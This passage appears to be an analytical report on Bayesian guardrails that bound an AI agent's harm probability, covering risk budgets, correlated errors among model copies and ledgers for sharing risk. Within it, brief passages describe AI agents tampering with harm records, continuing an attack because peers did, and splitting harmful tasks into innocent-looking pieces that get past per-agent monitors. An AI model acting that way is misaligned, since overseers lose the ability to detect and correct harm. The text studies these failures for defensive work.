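Each theory starts with a prior weight, a measure of how plausible it is before any data. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the observation's probability under that theory, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The rescaled weights are called posterior weights. The main theorem allows each observation to depend on earlier ones, which suits an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. It assumes that the theories form a list, possibly infinite, and that the true theory is on it with a prior weight above zero.

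The proof first shows that evidence rarely counts strongly against the true theory. Let W be 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true theory. Suppose the server company's backups restore successfully half the time, and the success rate under the only rival theory is 80 per cent. Both theories start with a weight of 0.5, so W starts at 2. If a test restore succeeds, the true theory's weight falls to 0.25 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.385, and W rises to 2.6. If it fails, the weight rises to 0.25 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.714, and W falls to 1.4. Each result happens half the time, so the average of W is still 2.

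This is true in general. An observation multiplies W by the average probability that the theories gave it, weighted by their plausibility, and divides it by the probability that the true theory gave it. To find the average of this factor, we weight each possible observation by its true probability, which cancels the divisor. That leaves a sum of average probabilities, which can't exceed 1. So W never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

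The next step uses Ville's inequality. If a supermartingale is never negative and starts at W₀, the probability that it ever reaches a level L is at most W₀/L. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If you buy at W₀ and sell when the price reaches L, your average proceeds are at least L times the chance of getting there. Nobody can profit on average from a price that never rises on average, so this product can't exceed W₀. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) describes Ville's inequality as a generalisation of Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance of a high value at a single moment rather than across all moments together. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls Ville's inequality "quite tight" in practice, meaning that the bound is not far above the true probability.

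The guardrail needs a lower bound on the posterior weight of the true theory, and setting L to 1/(δ × prior weight of the true theory) gives one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight never falls below δ times the prior weight. For example, if the prior weight is 0.001 and δ is 0.01, the posterior weight has at least a 99 per cent chance of never falling below 0.00001.

The guardrail can't determine which theory is true, so it keeps a set of plausible ones. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose four theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. With α at 0.1, the guardrail keeps only the first two, because the third theory's weight is below 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. With α at 0.05, it also keeps the third.

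The combined weight can't exceed 1, so any theory with a weight of at least α is in the set. This gives Proposition 4.4: if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then the true theory stays in the set at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ. Bengio and colleagues adapted this from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. As long as the true theory is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set can't be below the true one. Proposition 4.5 states this as a bound:

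true P(harm | action, data) ≤ highest P(harm | action, data) in the set,

for every possible action and at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Two weaker bounds

The paper also contains two bounds that don't need a set of plausible theories. Proposition 3.3 applies to independent draws from a fixed distribution (i.i.d. data). It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight, so another theory can have a higher product only if its harm probability is higher. From then on, the chosen theory doesn't understate the risk. But the proposition gives no way to tell when there is enough data, and an agent's data are not independent draws, because its actions influence them.

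Proposition 4.3 does not require independent draws, and its bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound divides the same highest product by δ times the prior weight of the true theory, which can make it too large to be useful. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 0.005, the divisor is about 4.9 × 10^-6. Even if the true theory has a posterior probability of 1 and its harm probability is only 0.0001, the bound is about 20, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

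### What the bound means for a budget

Proposition 4.5 is about single actions. It also implies a limit for the whole deployment, though Bengio and colleagues don't derive one. Suppose the guardrail accepts at most N actions, and accepts an action only if the highest harm probability in the set is at most C.

1. The chance that the bound is wrong at any time during the deployment is at most δ.
2. When the bound is right, an accepted action has a true harm probability of at most C. So the actions accepted while the bound is right produce at most N × C expected harms.
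3. Any harm comes either from one of those actions or from an action accepted while the bound was wrong. The probability of at least one harm is therefore at most δ + N × C.

The company can then divide its risk budget between the two terms:

B = δ + N × C, so C = (B − δ)/N.

The company pays for δ only once because the bound holds at all times together. If the bound could fail separately on each action with probability δ, the first term would be N × δ. With 30,000 actions and δ at 0.005, that would be 150, which is no limit on a probability. (Whether many running copies can share one δ is a separate matter.)

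However, this works only for a budget on the probability of at least one harm. If the bound is wrong, the guardrail might accept one harmful action after another, so expected harms could be as high as N × δ + N × C. For the server company, with 30,000 actions a month and δ = 0.005, the first term alone allows 150 expected losses. A company with a budget for expected harms needs either a δ below B/N or a rule that shuts down all its agents after the first harm, which works only if the company notices that harm.

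The simulated game of up to 25 moves avoids this problem, because the first harm ends it. The game has 1,024 equally likely theories. With a budget of 0.01 split equally, δ is 0.005 and C is 0.005 ÷ 25 = 0.0002. The plausibility cut-off α must be below 0.005 ÷ 1,024, or about 4.9 × 10^-6. Other splits give:

| Bound-failure probability δ | Threshold C | α must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00036 | 9.8 × 10^-7 |
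| 0.005 | 0.0002 | 4.9 × 10^-6 |
| 0.009 | 0.00004 | 8.8 × 10^-6 |

A long deployment probably calls for a smaller δ than an equal split gives. A smaller δ requires a smaller α, which keeps false theories in the set for longer, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. With independent observations, the log of the true theory's weight relative to a rival's grows on average by a fixed amount per observation. This amount is the relative entropy, which measures how much their predictions differ. If it is 0.1, a rival that starts with the same weight drops out after about 122 observations when α is 4.9 × 10^-6, and after about 138 when α is 9.8 × 10^-7. Cutting δ from 0.005 to 0.001 would therefore raise C by 80 per cent and keep the rival in the set for about 16 more observations.

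### Is the average good enough?

The posterior predictive probability is the simpler alternative. It averages the harm probability over all theories, weighted by their plausibility, and needs neither α nor δ. The whole budget can go to the threshold, so in the game C is 0.01 ÷ 25 = 0.0004.

Its guarantee is weaker, however, because it limits only the average risk over 1,024 possible worlds. If the true theory were drawn at random according to the prior weights, the posterior predictive probability would be exactly right given the data, and the total risk would be at most 0.01. But the agent could be certain to cause harm in ten of the worlds and safe in the rest, and the average would still be only 0.0098. The worst-case rule keeps the total risk to at most 0.01 in every world.

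The worst-case estimate matters more the less the company trusts its prior weights. If the weights are well calibrated, the average is correct and extra caution only blocks useful actions. But if the true theory has a prior weight of one in 1,000 when it should have had one in ten, the average may understate a danger a hundredfold until the data correct it. The worst-case rule requires only that the true theory's prior weight be above α/δ, even if that weight is far from the right one.

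The worst-case rule also helps when records of harm may be false. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when the system records harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so data from that period can't distinguish them. The second may even have the larger weight, but both stay in the set if α is small enough. If tampering with the records is a harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before any data distinguish the theories.

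### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues compared the rules in the game mentioned above, which they call an exploding bandit. (A "bandit" is a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts.) It works like this:

- There are ten arms. Each has a random selection of ten possible features, which the agent can see.
- Each feature is worth either one point or nothing, and the agent doesn't know which. The 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations are the theories.
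- An arm pays the total value of its features plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent learns from each payout and tends to choose arms that it expects to pay well.
- If a payout exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. High rewards are therefore dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.
- The guardrail checks every arm before each move. If it rejects all ten, the episode ends without an explosion.

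The experiment ran 10,000 episodes with several values of C and four guardrails. One guardrail used the true harm probabilities, which no real guardrail could know. The other three used the posterior predictive probability, Proposition 3.3 and Proposition 4.5, respectively.

The guardrail with the true probabilities had almost no explosions when C was small enough, but many when C was 0.1. The posterior predictive guardrail had none at small values of C. At larger values explosions were frequent, and it generally earned less than the guardrail with the true probabilities.

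The results for Proposition 4.5 depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the guardrail used only the most plausible theories and rejected few arms, so the bandit often exploded. Allowing riskier arms raised the reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1, explosions happened so early that the reward began to fall. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, even at larger values of C, and both explosions and rewards were low. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the posterior predictive guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 was about as cautious as the one with a very low α, although the game breaks that proposition's assumptions.

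The game therefore offers little evidence that the worst-case rule works better in practice than the average. The theorem's guarantee is informative only if α is below 1/1,024, or about 0.001, and the guardrail was extremely cautious at low values of α. In a separate run of 10,000 episodes without rejections or explosions, the rule overestimated the harm at larger values of α far more often than the theorem guarantees. But at those values it usually underestimated the harm of the most dangerous actions.

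A rough calculation from the rules of the game explains the caution. The limit for an explosion is about 4 points, so an arm with an average payout of 3 has a harm probability of around 0.15. That probability falls to about 0.02 for an average payout of 2, 0.001 for a payout of 1 and 0.00003 for a payout of 0. With C at 0.0002, only arms with an average payout of zero can pass, and about two thirds of episodes have no such arm. A budget of 0.01 would therefore make the game nearly unplayable even for a guardrail that knew the true probabilities.

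At a C of 0.1, the worst case and the average differ more. Before the first move, all 1,024 theories are in the set if α is small, including the one in which every feature is worth a point. The worst-case guardrail then accepts only arms with at most two features, and 43 per cent of episodes have such an arm. In the other 57 per cent, it would end the game before the agent had learned anything. A guardrail that uses the average accepts arms with up to four features, and 99 per cent of episodes have one.

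Playing more moves doesn't resolve the uncertainty quickly either. After 25 moves, a theory that is wrong about only one feature would typically still have about 0.002 times the weight of the true theory. That is about 400 times the α of 4.9 × 10^-6 that a budget of 0.01 requires.

### Choosing α without knowing the truth

To choose α, the company needs the prior weight of the true theory, but it doesn't know which theory is true. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below an estimate of that weight. They call this one of the main weaknesses of their results and say they can't offer general guidance because the estimate depends on the prior.

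Their own experiment is more encouraging than the bandit. They simulated an AI that learns to imitate a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The AI gives each choice the lowest probability that any plausible theory assigns to the travel agent making it. When the theories disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the AI asks the travel agent. With about half a million theories and α at 10^-14, the AI asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs. No client quit in any run.

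So a tiny α need not stop an agent from working. This was probably possible because the AI could ask for help when it was unsure and had time to learn. A guardrail could similarly pass uncertain actions to a person, whose answers would add to the data. For file B, the agent could look for a backup before deleting anything. Suppose it finds one, and this evidence would be a million times less likely if no backup existed. The weight of the "no backup" theory then falls from 10^-7 to about 10^-13, and the theory drops out of the set for any α above that.

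A company can also collect data before deployment and use the posterior weights as the new prior weights. Cohen and colleagues suggest this for their imitator. If early data raised the true theory's weight in the bandit from 1/1,024 to 1/8, α could rise from 4.9 × 10^-6 to 0.0006 with the same δ. The gain is small if most false theories predict nearly the same data as the true one.

*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives a method that doesn't require estimating the prior weight of the truth. The method keeps a theory in the set as long as its posterior weight is more than δ times its prior weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory then stays in the set at all times, for any nonzero prior weight. The paper uses this method to estimate the numbers of red and green balls in an urn. Even a prior that put almost no weight on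 the true numbers gave valid results, though with wider ranges.

For a guardrail, wider ranges mean more rejections. For example, a theory with a prior weight of 10^-100 could imply that every deletion destroys an archive nobody has opened yet. If it predicts everything else as well as the true theory does, it never leaves the set, and the guardrail rejects every deletion. With a fixed α of 10^-6, the theory would never enter the set, but the company would have no guarantee if the theory were true. The guarantee covers all worlds with a prior weight above α/δ, so the choice of α and δ determines which worlds it covers.

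### What if the true theory isn't on the list?

All these bounds assume realizability, which means the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero. No computer model describes the world exactly, so in the strict sense this assumption is nearly always false. Cohen and colleagues call it infeasible in many settings.

Bengio and colleagues use a fair coin to show what can go wrong. Only two theories have any prior weight, and both are false. One gives heads a probability of 70 per cent and the other gives it 30 per cent, though the argument works for any such pair. After 100 tosses, a lead of ten for heads or tails is ordinary, and it gives odds of about 4,800 to one in favour of one of the theories. Later tosses can reverse those odds, and the weights never settle. With α at 0.001, the set would often contain only one of the two theories, and the guardrail would rely on that theory's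 harm probability.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on the 2024 paper, argues that the assumption is circular. To know that the true theory is on the list, a developer would have to check that the system can model the world accurately enough to predict harm, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. The note concludes that if the assumption fails, the bound gives us no information, and there is no fallback for theories that are approximately right.

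The theorem does provide a limited fallback. Suppose the list contains a theory that never understates the probability of any course of events, including harms, by more than a factor of K. If α is below δ times that theory's prior weight, the chance of a harm according to the theory is at most δ + N × C, so the real chance is at most K times that. This can work well for short runs. If a theory understates probabilities by at most 1 per cent at each step, K is 1.01^25, or about 1.28, over 25 steps. Over 30,000 steps, K is about 10^130, which makes the bound useless. Keeping K below 2 over that many steps would require an error below about 0.002 per cent at each step. The note is therefore wrong that an approximately correct theory never helps, but its conclusion mostly holds for a real deployment.

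Bengio and colleagues reply that if the true theory is missing and the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the posterior weight moves to the theories closest to the true one in relative entropy. But those theories are closest in predicting all the data, and harms may be a tiny part of it. If an action's true harm probability is one in a million and a theory puts it at one in a billion, the mistake adds only about 0.000006 to the relative entropy per observation. A theory that makes this mistake but predicts disk temperatures slightly better could therefore get more of the posterior weight than one that gets the harm probability right. The reply also doesn't extend to Proposition 4.5, which covers an agent's data.

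Another reply is to make the list broad enough that it must contain the true theory. Bengio writes of needing a "sufficiently broad prior". The 2026 safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, still requires at least one correct model, and argues that natural language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length can express every known scientific theory. That makes a positive prior weight more believable, but the weight may be tiny. If each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior weight, a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a weight of about 10^-301. With δ at 0.005, α would then have to be below 5 × 10^-304. The guardrail would be harder to use, because it would have to account for a vast number of strange theories until the data ruled them out.

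The 2026 paper also makes a more modest claim, which measures safety by the posterior probabilities rather than the unknown truth. Its threshold limits a rise in the log-odds of harm. The paper states that its theorems don't establish whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers.

A third possibility, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem, is a bound that needs only partial theories. A person deciding whether to delete an archive thinks of a few ways it could go wrong, such as a corrupt backup or a wrong file name, without modeling the whole world. A bound based on such partial theories wouldn't need one theory that gets everything right, and it would be much easier to compute. Nobody has yet proved such a bound for this kind of guardrail, and a list of partial theories could still leave out the way an action would actually cause harm.

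Even if the list of theories includes the true one, a system still has to compute the posterior weights and search the set for the highest harm probability before each action. In a post introducing the paper, a member of Bengio's team agreed that building such a system is the hard part, and described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

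## What changes when many copies run at once?

If a company runs M instances and each takes n accepted actions in a period, the action count is N = M × n. With 4,000 instances instead of 40, the server company's N would rise from 30,000 to 3 million a month, and splitting the 0.01 budget equally would lower C from 3.3 × 10^-7 to 3.3 × 10^-9.

This arithmetic treats 4,000 copies as one agent that takes many actions, and it gives the correct expected harm if the harm estimates are correct. But the copies all run the same model, and the same estimator checks them all. If its estimate is wrong for a certain kind of deletion by one copy, it will probably be wrong for the other 3,999.

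### The same expected harm, spread differently

Compare two deployments that each take a billion actions:

- **Independent risks.** Every action has a harm probability of 10^-9, independently of the others.
- **A shared blind spot.** There is a 0.1 per cent chance that the estimator overlooks some danger, in which case every action has a harm probability of 10^-6. Otherwise no action can cause harm.

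Suppose the copies take 10^9 actions in total. If each action has an independent 10^-9 risk of harm, the expected number of harms is 10^9 × 10^-9 = 1. The expected number is also 1 if there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the copies share a blind spot that gives each action a 10^-6 risk, and no risk otherwise, because 0.001 × 10^9 × 10^-6 = 1. Before the first action, a calibrated estimator would give a risk of 10^-9 per action in both cases. But with independent risks, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one harm, and when any occur there are usually only one or two. With the shared blind spot, there is a 0.1 per cent chance of about 1,000 harms.

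As in the earlier comparison of frequent accidents with a rare disaster, the units of the budget decide which deployment is acceptable:

| Budget | Independent risks | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.01 expected harms | Exceeded (1) | Exceeded (1) |
| At most a 1% chance of any harm | Exceeded (63%) | Met (0.1%) |
| At most a 0.01% chance of 100 or more harms | Met (practically zero) | Exceeded (0.1%) |

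A company that budgets only for the chance of at least one harm would accept a blind spot that could cause a thousand harms at once.

Stopping every copy after the first harm greatly reduces the expected harms from a blind spot. If there is one, the first harm would come after about nine hours on average at a billion actions a year. If the company noticed immediately and shut everything down, expected harms would fall from 1 to 0.001. If it took a week to notice, about 19 more harms would follow, and expected harms would be 0.02. With independent risks, there is still a 63 per cent chance of a first harm, which this kind of shutdown can't prevent.

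### A floor under the total risk

Lowering C doesn't protect against a blind spot that makes dangerous actions look perfectly safe. Let ε be the probability of such a blind spot, and h the harm probability it gives each accepted action. If the actions are otherwise independent, the total risk is at least

ε × (1 − (1 − h)^N).

As N grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and the floor approaches ε. With ε at 0.001 and h at 10^-6, the floor is 0.000001 for 1,000 actions, 0.00063 for a million and 0.001 for a billion. The threshold C doesn't appear in the formula, so lowering it, even to 10^-20, doesn't lower the floor unless the guardrail becomes strict enough to reject the blind-spot actions too.

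Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe the same problem in scientific reports on catastrophic risks, such as the risk that a particle accelerator could threaten humanity. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion really gives the risk on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed).

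If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would mean a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The problem is worse for an AI deployment, because if the argument is flawed, even a small risk per action can make catastrophe nearly certain over a billion actions.

A flaw can generally make an estimate too high as easily as too low, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so a flaw has probably made it too low.

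Nobody has measured ε for a harm guardrail. Ord and colleagues suggest that one in 1,000 is optimistic for scientific papers. A statistical model they cite estimates that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of medical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. A guardrail depends on a trained neural network as well as an argument, so an ε well below one in 1,000 would need good evidence.

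For the worst-case Bayesian guardrail, ε comes on top of the bound-failure probability δ. That figure covers the chance of misleading data when the theorem's assumptions hold, while ε covers a missing true theory or a bug in the code. The budget for at least one harm becomes

B = ε + δ + N × C.

If the server company puts ε at 0.001 and δ at 0.005, its budget of 0.01 leaves 0.004 for 30,000 actions, and C is 1.3 × 10^-7. If it puts ε at 0.02, no threshold can meet the budget. The company would then have to accept far fewer actions, choose a larger budget, or find a second safeguard that is unlikely to share the flaw.

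### Common-cause failure

Engineers have long known that backups can fail together. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes the standard treatment for safety equipment, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The model divides a component's failures into independent failures and those with a common cause that disables all the redundant components at once. β is the fraction of failures that have a common cause.

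Take two pressure sensors, either of which can shut down a chemical plant. Let f be the chance that a sensor breaks unnoticed between two tests. Averaged over the time between tests, the chance that both are broken when the plant needs them is about

((1 − β) × f)² ÷ 3 + β × f ÷ 2.

The first term covers two separate faults that happen to overlap, and the second covers a single cause that breaks both sensors. With f at 0.02, one sensor alone fails about 1 per cent of the times it is needed. A second sensor cuts this to 0.013 per cent if β is zero, but only to 0.11 per cent if β is 10 per cent. Most of that 0.11 per cent comes from the common cause, and a third or fourth sensor wouldn't reduce that part.

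For the sensors and valves in safety systems, the checklist in IEC 61508 gives a β between 1 and 10 per cent. Engineers reach a value by answering questions about how much the components differ in design, location and maintenance, although Rausand and Lundteigen note that critics say the scores seem arbitrary. Shared software is one of the listed reasons to expect joint failures. Two instances of the same estimator share all of their software and training, so β for mistakes in what the model has learned must be close to 100 per cent, and running the estimator twice gives hardly any protection against them.

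The effect is largest where a safety case multiplies many small probabilities. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten protections that each fail 10 per cent of the time. The probability that all ten fail together is 10^-10 if they are independent and 0.1 if they always fail in the same conditions. In the beta-factor model, a β of 5 per cent would give 0.005, which is 50 million times the independent figure.

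### Do different models make different mistakes?

A company could check each action with a second guardrail built on another company's model, and reject the action if either objects. Let s be the chance that one guardrail misses a dangerous action, and φ the correlation between the two guardrails' misses. If both have the same miss rate, the chance that both miss is

s² + φ × s × (1 − s).

The earlier example had 1,000 dangerous actions among a billion, a miss rate of one in 1,000 and 0.1 expected harms from the one missed action. A second guardrail changes this as follows:

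| Correlation φ | Chance that both miss | Expected harms from misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.39 | 0.00039 | 0.039 |
| 0.77 | 0.00077 | 0.077 |

The misses alone would use the whole budget of 0.01 at a correlation of about 0.1. Most measured correlations between AI models are much higher.

The 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Kohli converts the correlation, φ, into a number of independent votes using k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ) for k models. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only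 about 2.6.

Other tasks give similar or worse results. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were worth 1.6 independent ones. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different small models made rough numerical estimates whose errors correlated at 0.59, so 30 models were worth 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) is probably the closest match to a harm estimator, because its models gave probabilities for real events. The errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

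Many of these models are now old, but newer ones may be even more alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. Accurate models agreed on their mistakes more than weak ones did, even when they came from different companies.

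None of these experiments measured rare misses of dangerous actions. The models in Kohli's panel were wrong about a third of the time, and the correlation between two guardrails that each miss one action in 1,000 could be higher or lower than theirs. Diversity helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites one experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131, and another in which combining models gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent. The paper recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a model changes, because different vendors often train on the same public data.

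A different kind of safeguard is likely to help more than another language model. For example, a fixed rule that forbids deleting anything without a tested backup can also fail, but it shares no training data with the estimator.

Copies of the agent also tend to propose the same thing at the same time. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started work together chose the same name for their branch of the code. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a cyberattack by a group of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during which one agent reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were. Anderson concludes that once one instance goes wrong, others are likely to follow, and recommends monitors from a different model family than the agents. Dangerous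 proposals may therefore reach a guardrail in bursts. If the share of dangerous proposals jumps from one in a million to one in 1,000 for a day, the guardrail will miss a thousand times as many that day.

### Splitting the budget between copies

The simplest way to share the budget is to give each copy an equal part, B/M. Each of the server company's 40 instances would get 0.00025 a month and track its own use. The instances don't need to communicate, and expected harms stay within 0.01 if the estimates are right. But copying the database has a harm probability of 0.0002, so an instance that needs to do this twice in a month can't, even if the other 39 have used nothing.

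A central ledger, from which every copy deducts its risk, avoids this waste. It also detects when the combined risk is too high, which no single copy can do from its own actions. In Mohammadi's simulation of purchasing agents, limits on each purchase and on each agent's rate of buying kept ten agents within the company's tolerance for losses. Losses reached 2.4 times the tolerance with 50 agents and 48 times with 1,000, although every purchase was within its limit. With a ledger, losses stayed at about half the tolerance for every number of agents tested. Dividing the tolerance into fixed shares, smaller when there are more agents, would also have kept the total down, but limits that stay the same for each agent can't.

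The ledger has to deduct an action's risk before the action happens. Suppose it has 0.001 left and all 40 instances read that balance at the same moment. If each then takes an action with a risk of 0.001, the total risk is 0.04, four times the monthly budget. Waiting for actual losses is also too slow. Mohammadi tested a system that stopped all agents once observed losses reached the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when they were visible immediately, and at 2.2 times when they took 50 time steps to show up.

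Checking a central balance before every action takes time, though perhaps not much. Mohammadi's ledger took 2.6 microseconds per reservation on one machine, but it kept everything in memory. A ledger that survives a crash also has to write to permanent storage, and one that spans several machines has to keep them in agreement.

If the ledger fails, the copies either stop working or act without a limit. Combining the two methods makes this less abrupt. The ledger gives each copy a small allowance and deducts it from the balance immediately, and the copy requests more when it runs low. With allowances of 0.00001, the 40 copies hold at most 0.0004 in total, or 4 per cent of the budget. During an outage, a full allowance lets a copy take 1,000 routine actions at 10^-8 each before it has to stop. The ledger must count any allowance it loses track of as spent. A new copy started from a snapshot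 of an old one must not inherit its allowance, or both will spend it.

None of these methods corrects a shared error. If the estimator puts a dangerous action at 10^-14, the ledger deducts 10^-14.

### One bound or many

δ enters the risk budget either once or once per copy, depending on how the copies learn. If all the copies send their observations to one set of posterior weights and use the same worst-case bound, only one bound can fail, so δ is counted once, however many copies run.

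If each copy keeps its own posterior and learns only from its own data, there are M bounds. Any of them can fail, so the union bound gives M × δ + M × n × C. To keep the chance that any bound fails at or below 0.005, each of the 40 copies needs a δ of 0.000125.

A smaller δ only slightly delays ruling out a false theory. At the relative entropy of 0.1 per observation used earlier, a δ that is 40 times smaller adds about 37 observations. The bigger problem is that each copy has only a fortieth of the data.

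With the same δ per bound, separate posteriors don't reduce expected harms. Separate bounds allow M × δ × n expected harms, which equals the N × δ that a single shared bound allows. But separate failures would usually affect one copy at a time, so a company that mainly fears a very large event might prefer separate posteriors. This advantage disappears if the copies all use the same list of theories and the true theory isn't on it.

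### Harm that no single action causes

The proof that a limit on each action keeps the total within the budget assumes that each estimate accounts for everything that came before. When instances act at the same moment, their estimates may not account for each other's actions. Suppose the company stores an archive on three machines, and three instances each decide to delete a different copy to free up space. Each check finds the other two copies still in place and puts the risk near zero. All three deletions go ahead, and the archive is lost.

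A queue can prevent this. If the guardrail handles the three proposals in order and includes each accepted deletion in the context of the next check, it will assign the last deletion a harm probability close to 1. Only actions that affect the same things need to wait for each other.

Even with a queue, a check can miss the combined harm of many copies if it measures one action's effect while holding everything else fixed, as the per-query check in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* does. If 1,000 copies are about to send requests to a server that 100 requests would crash, stopping any one of them would not prevent the crash. The paper relies on the training process to keep the system below its threshold for the whole deployment. Overloads like this happen in practice. In one Anthropic run, agents sharing a job queue with limited capacity sent 2.4 million requests, and the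 system accepted 117 jobs.

Copies can also divide a harmful task into harmless pieces. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that agents can each be safe and still form an unsafe system. One agent can prepare a piece and another can run it, while each agent's monitor sees only one part. A monitor that reads every agent's context would see the whole task, but the agents may belong to different companies. Anderson describes a case in which a hacking group got past Claude's safeguards by having it split a spying campaign into innocent-looking subtasks for other Claude agents. Even a single agent can do harm in small steps. In *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, harm arose from a series of individually plausible actions in 21 per cent of runs on average.

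Groups of agents can produce bad results without any attacker. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group of users with a team that had a separate agent for each user. In one of the paper's four settings, agents had to find urgent appointments for patients at a fully booked clinic. When the information about a patient arrived over several calls, a single Claude Opus 5 agent succeeded for 85 per cent of patients and a team of Claude Opus 5 agents for 70 per cent. With one of OpenAI's models, the figures were 93 and 57 per cent.

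In another setting, where agents placed a group order or booking, missing context was a large part of the problem. Other agents almost always sent the relevant request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had the request in context only 47 to 67 per cent of the time when it placed the order. Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed episodes, blocking each order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 per cent of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 46 per cent of plain reruns. A harm guardrail could also require the agent to read its messages before the guardrail estimates harm.

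More context doesn't help if no agent considers itself responsible for the combined result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch 95 per cent of cases and to keep costs low, and no program could do both. Teams of one manager and eight coders built programs that caught fewer cases than those built by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with two other models, and 1 to 5 with the two weakest. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and more likely to ignore or explain away a problem outside their own part. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. Teams matched a single agent when they had both a written safety specification and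 a safety lead who could change any part of the program.

Neither experiment included a guardrail that estimates harm probabilities, but the sepsis program shows where one could fail. Each coder contributes an edit to one file, and no edit harms a patient by itself. The company can treat putting the finished program into use as a separate action and estimate the harm from the whole program across all the patients it will affect. That estimate will be much larger than the estimate for any single edit, so the action needs more of the budget than an equal split would give it.

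## Should the limit apply to total risk or to added risk?

Some harm can happen whatever the agent does. Suppose the server company keeps an archive of customer data on an ageing disk, which has a 0.001 chance of failing this month and destroying the archive. If the guardrail compares the total probability of losing customer data with its threshold, even reading a log file gets a value of about 0.001. That is about 3,000 times the limit of 3.3 × 10^-7, so the guardrail rejects the read and everything else the agent proposes, including moving the archive to a new disk, which would cut the risk to 0.0002.

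Dividing the budget among actions avoided this problem by counting only harms that an action causes. A guardrail can do the same by limiting added risk, which is the probability of harm with the action minus the probability without it. Reading the log file then adds no risk and moving the archive lowers the risk by 0.0008, so both pass. A high background risk is a reason to replace the disk, and a guardrail shouldn't block the replacement. But the result can change completely depending on how "without it" is defined.

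### ARIA's comparison with doing nothing

In ARIA's example specification, Dalrymple counts an injury only if the person would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. In principle, a verifier could check this by fixing every unknown in the world model, such as the weather or the state of a disk, and running the model with the AI acting and again with it idle. An injury counts if it appears only in the run with the AI acting.

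This is stricter than subtracting one probability from another. Suppose the 0.0002 risk of moving the archive is the chance that the transfer corrupts it. In nearly all those cases the old disk would have lasted the month, so the AI would have caused a loss that wouldn't otherwise have happened. ARIA's specification puts the risk at about 0.0002 and a limit of 3.3 × 10^-7 rules the move out, although the move makes a loss less likely overall. The two measures are related by

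added risk = chance of causing the harm − chance of preventing it.

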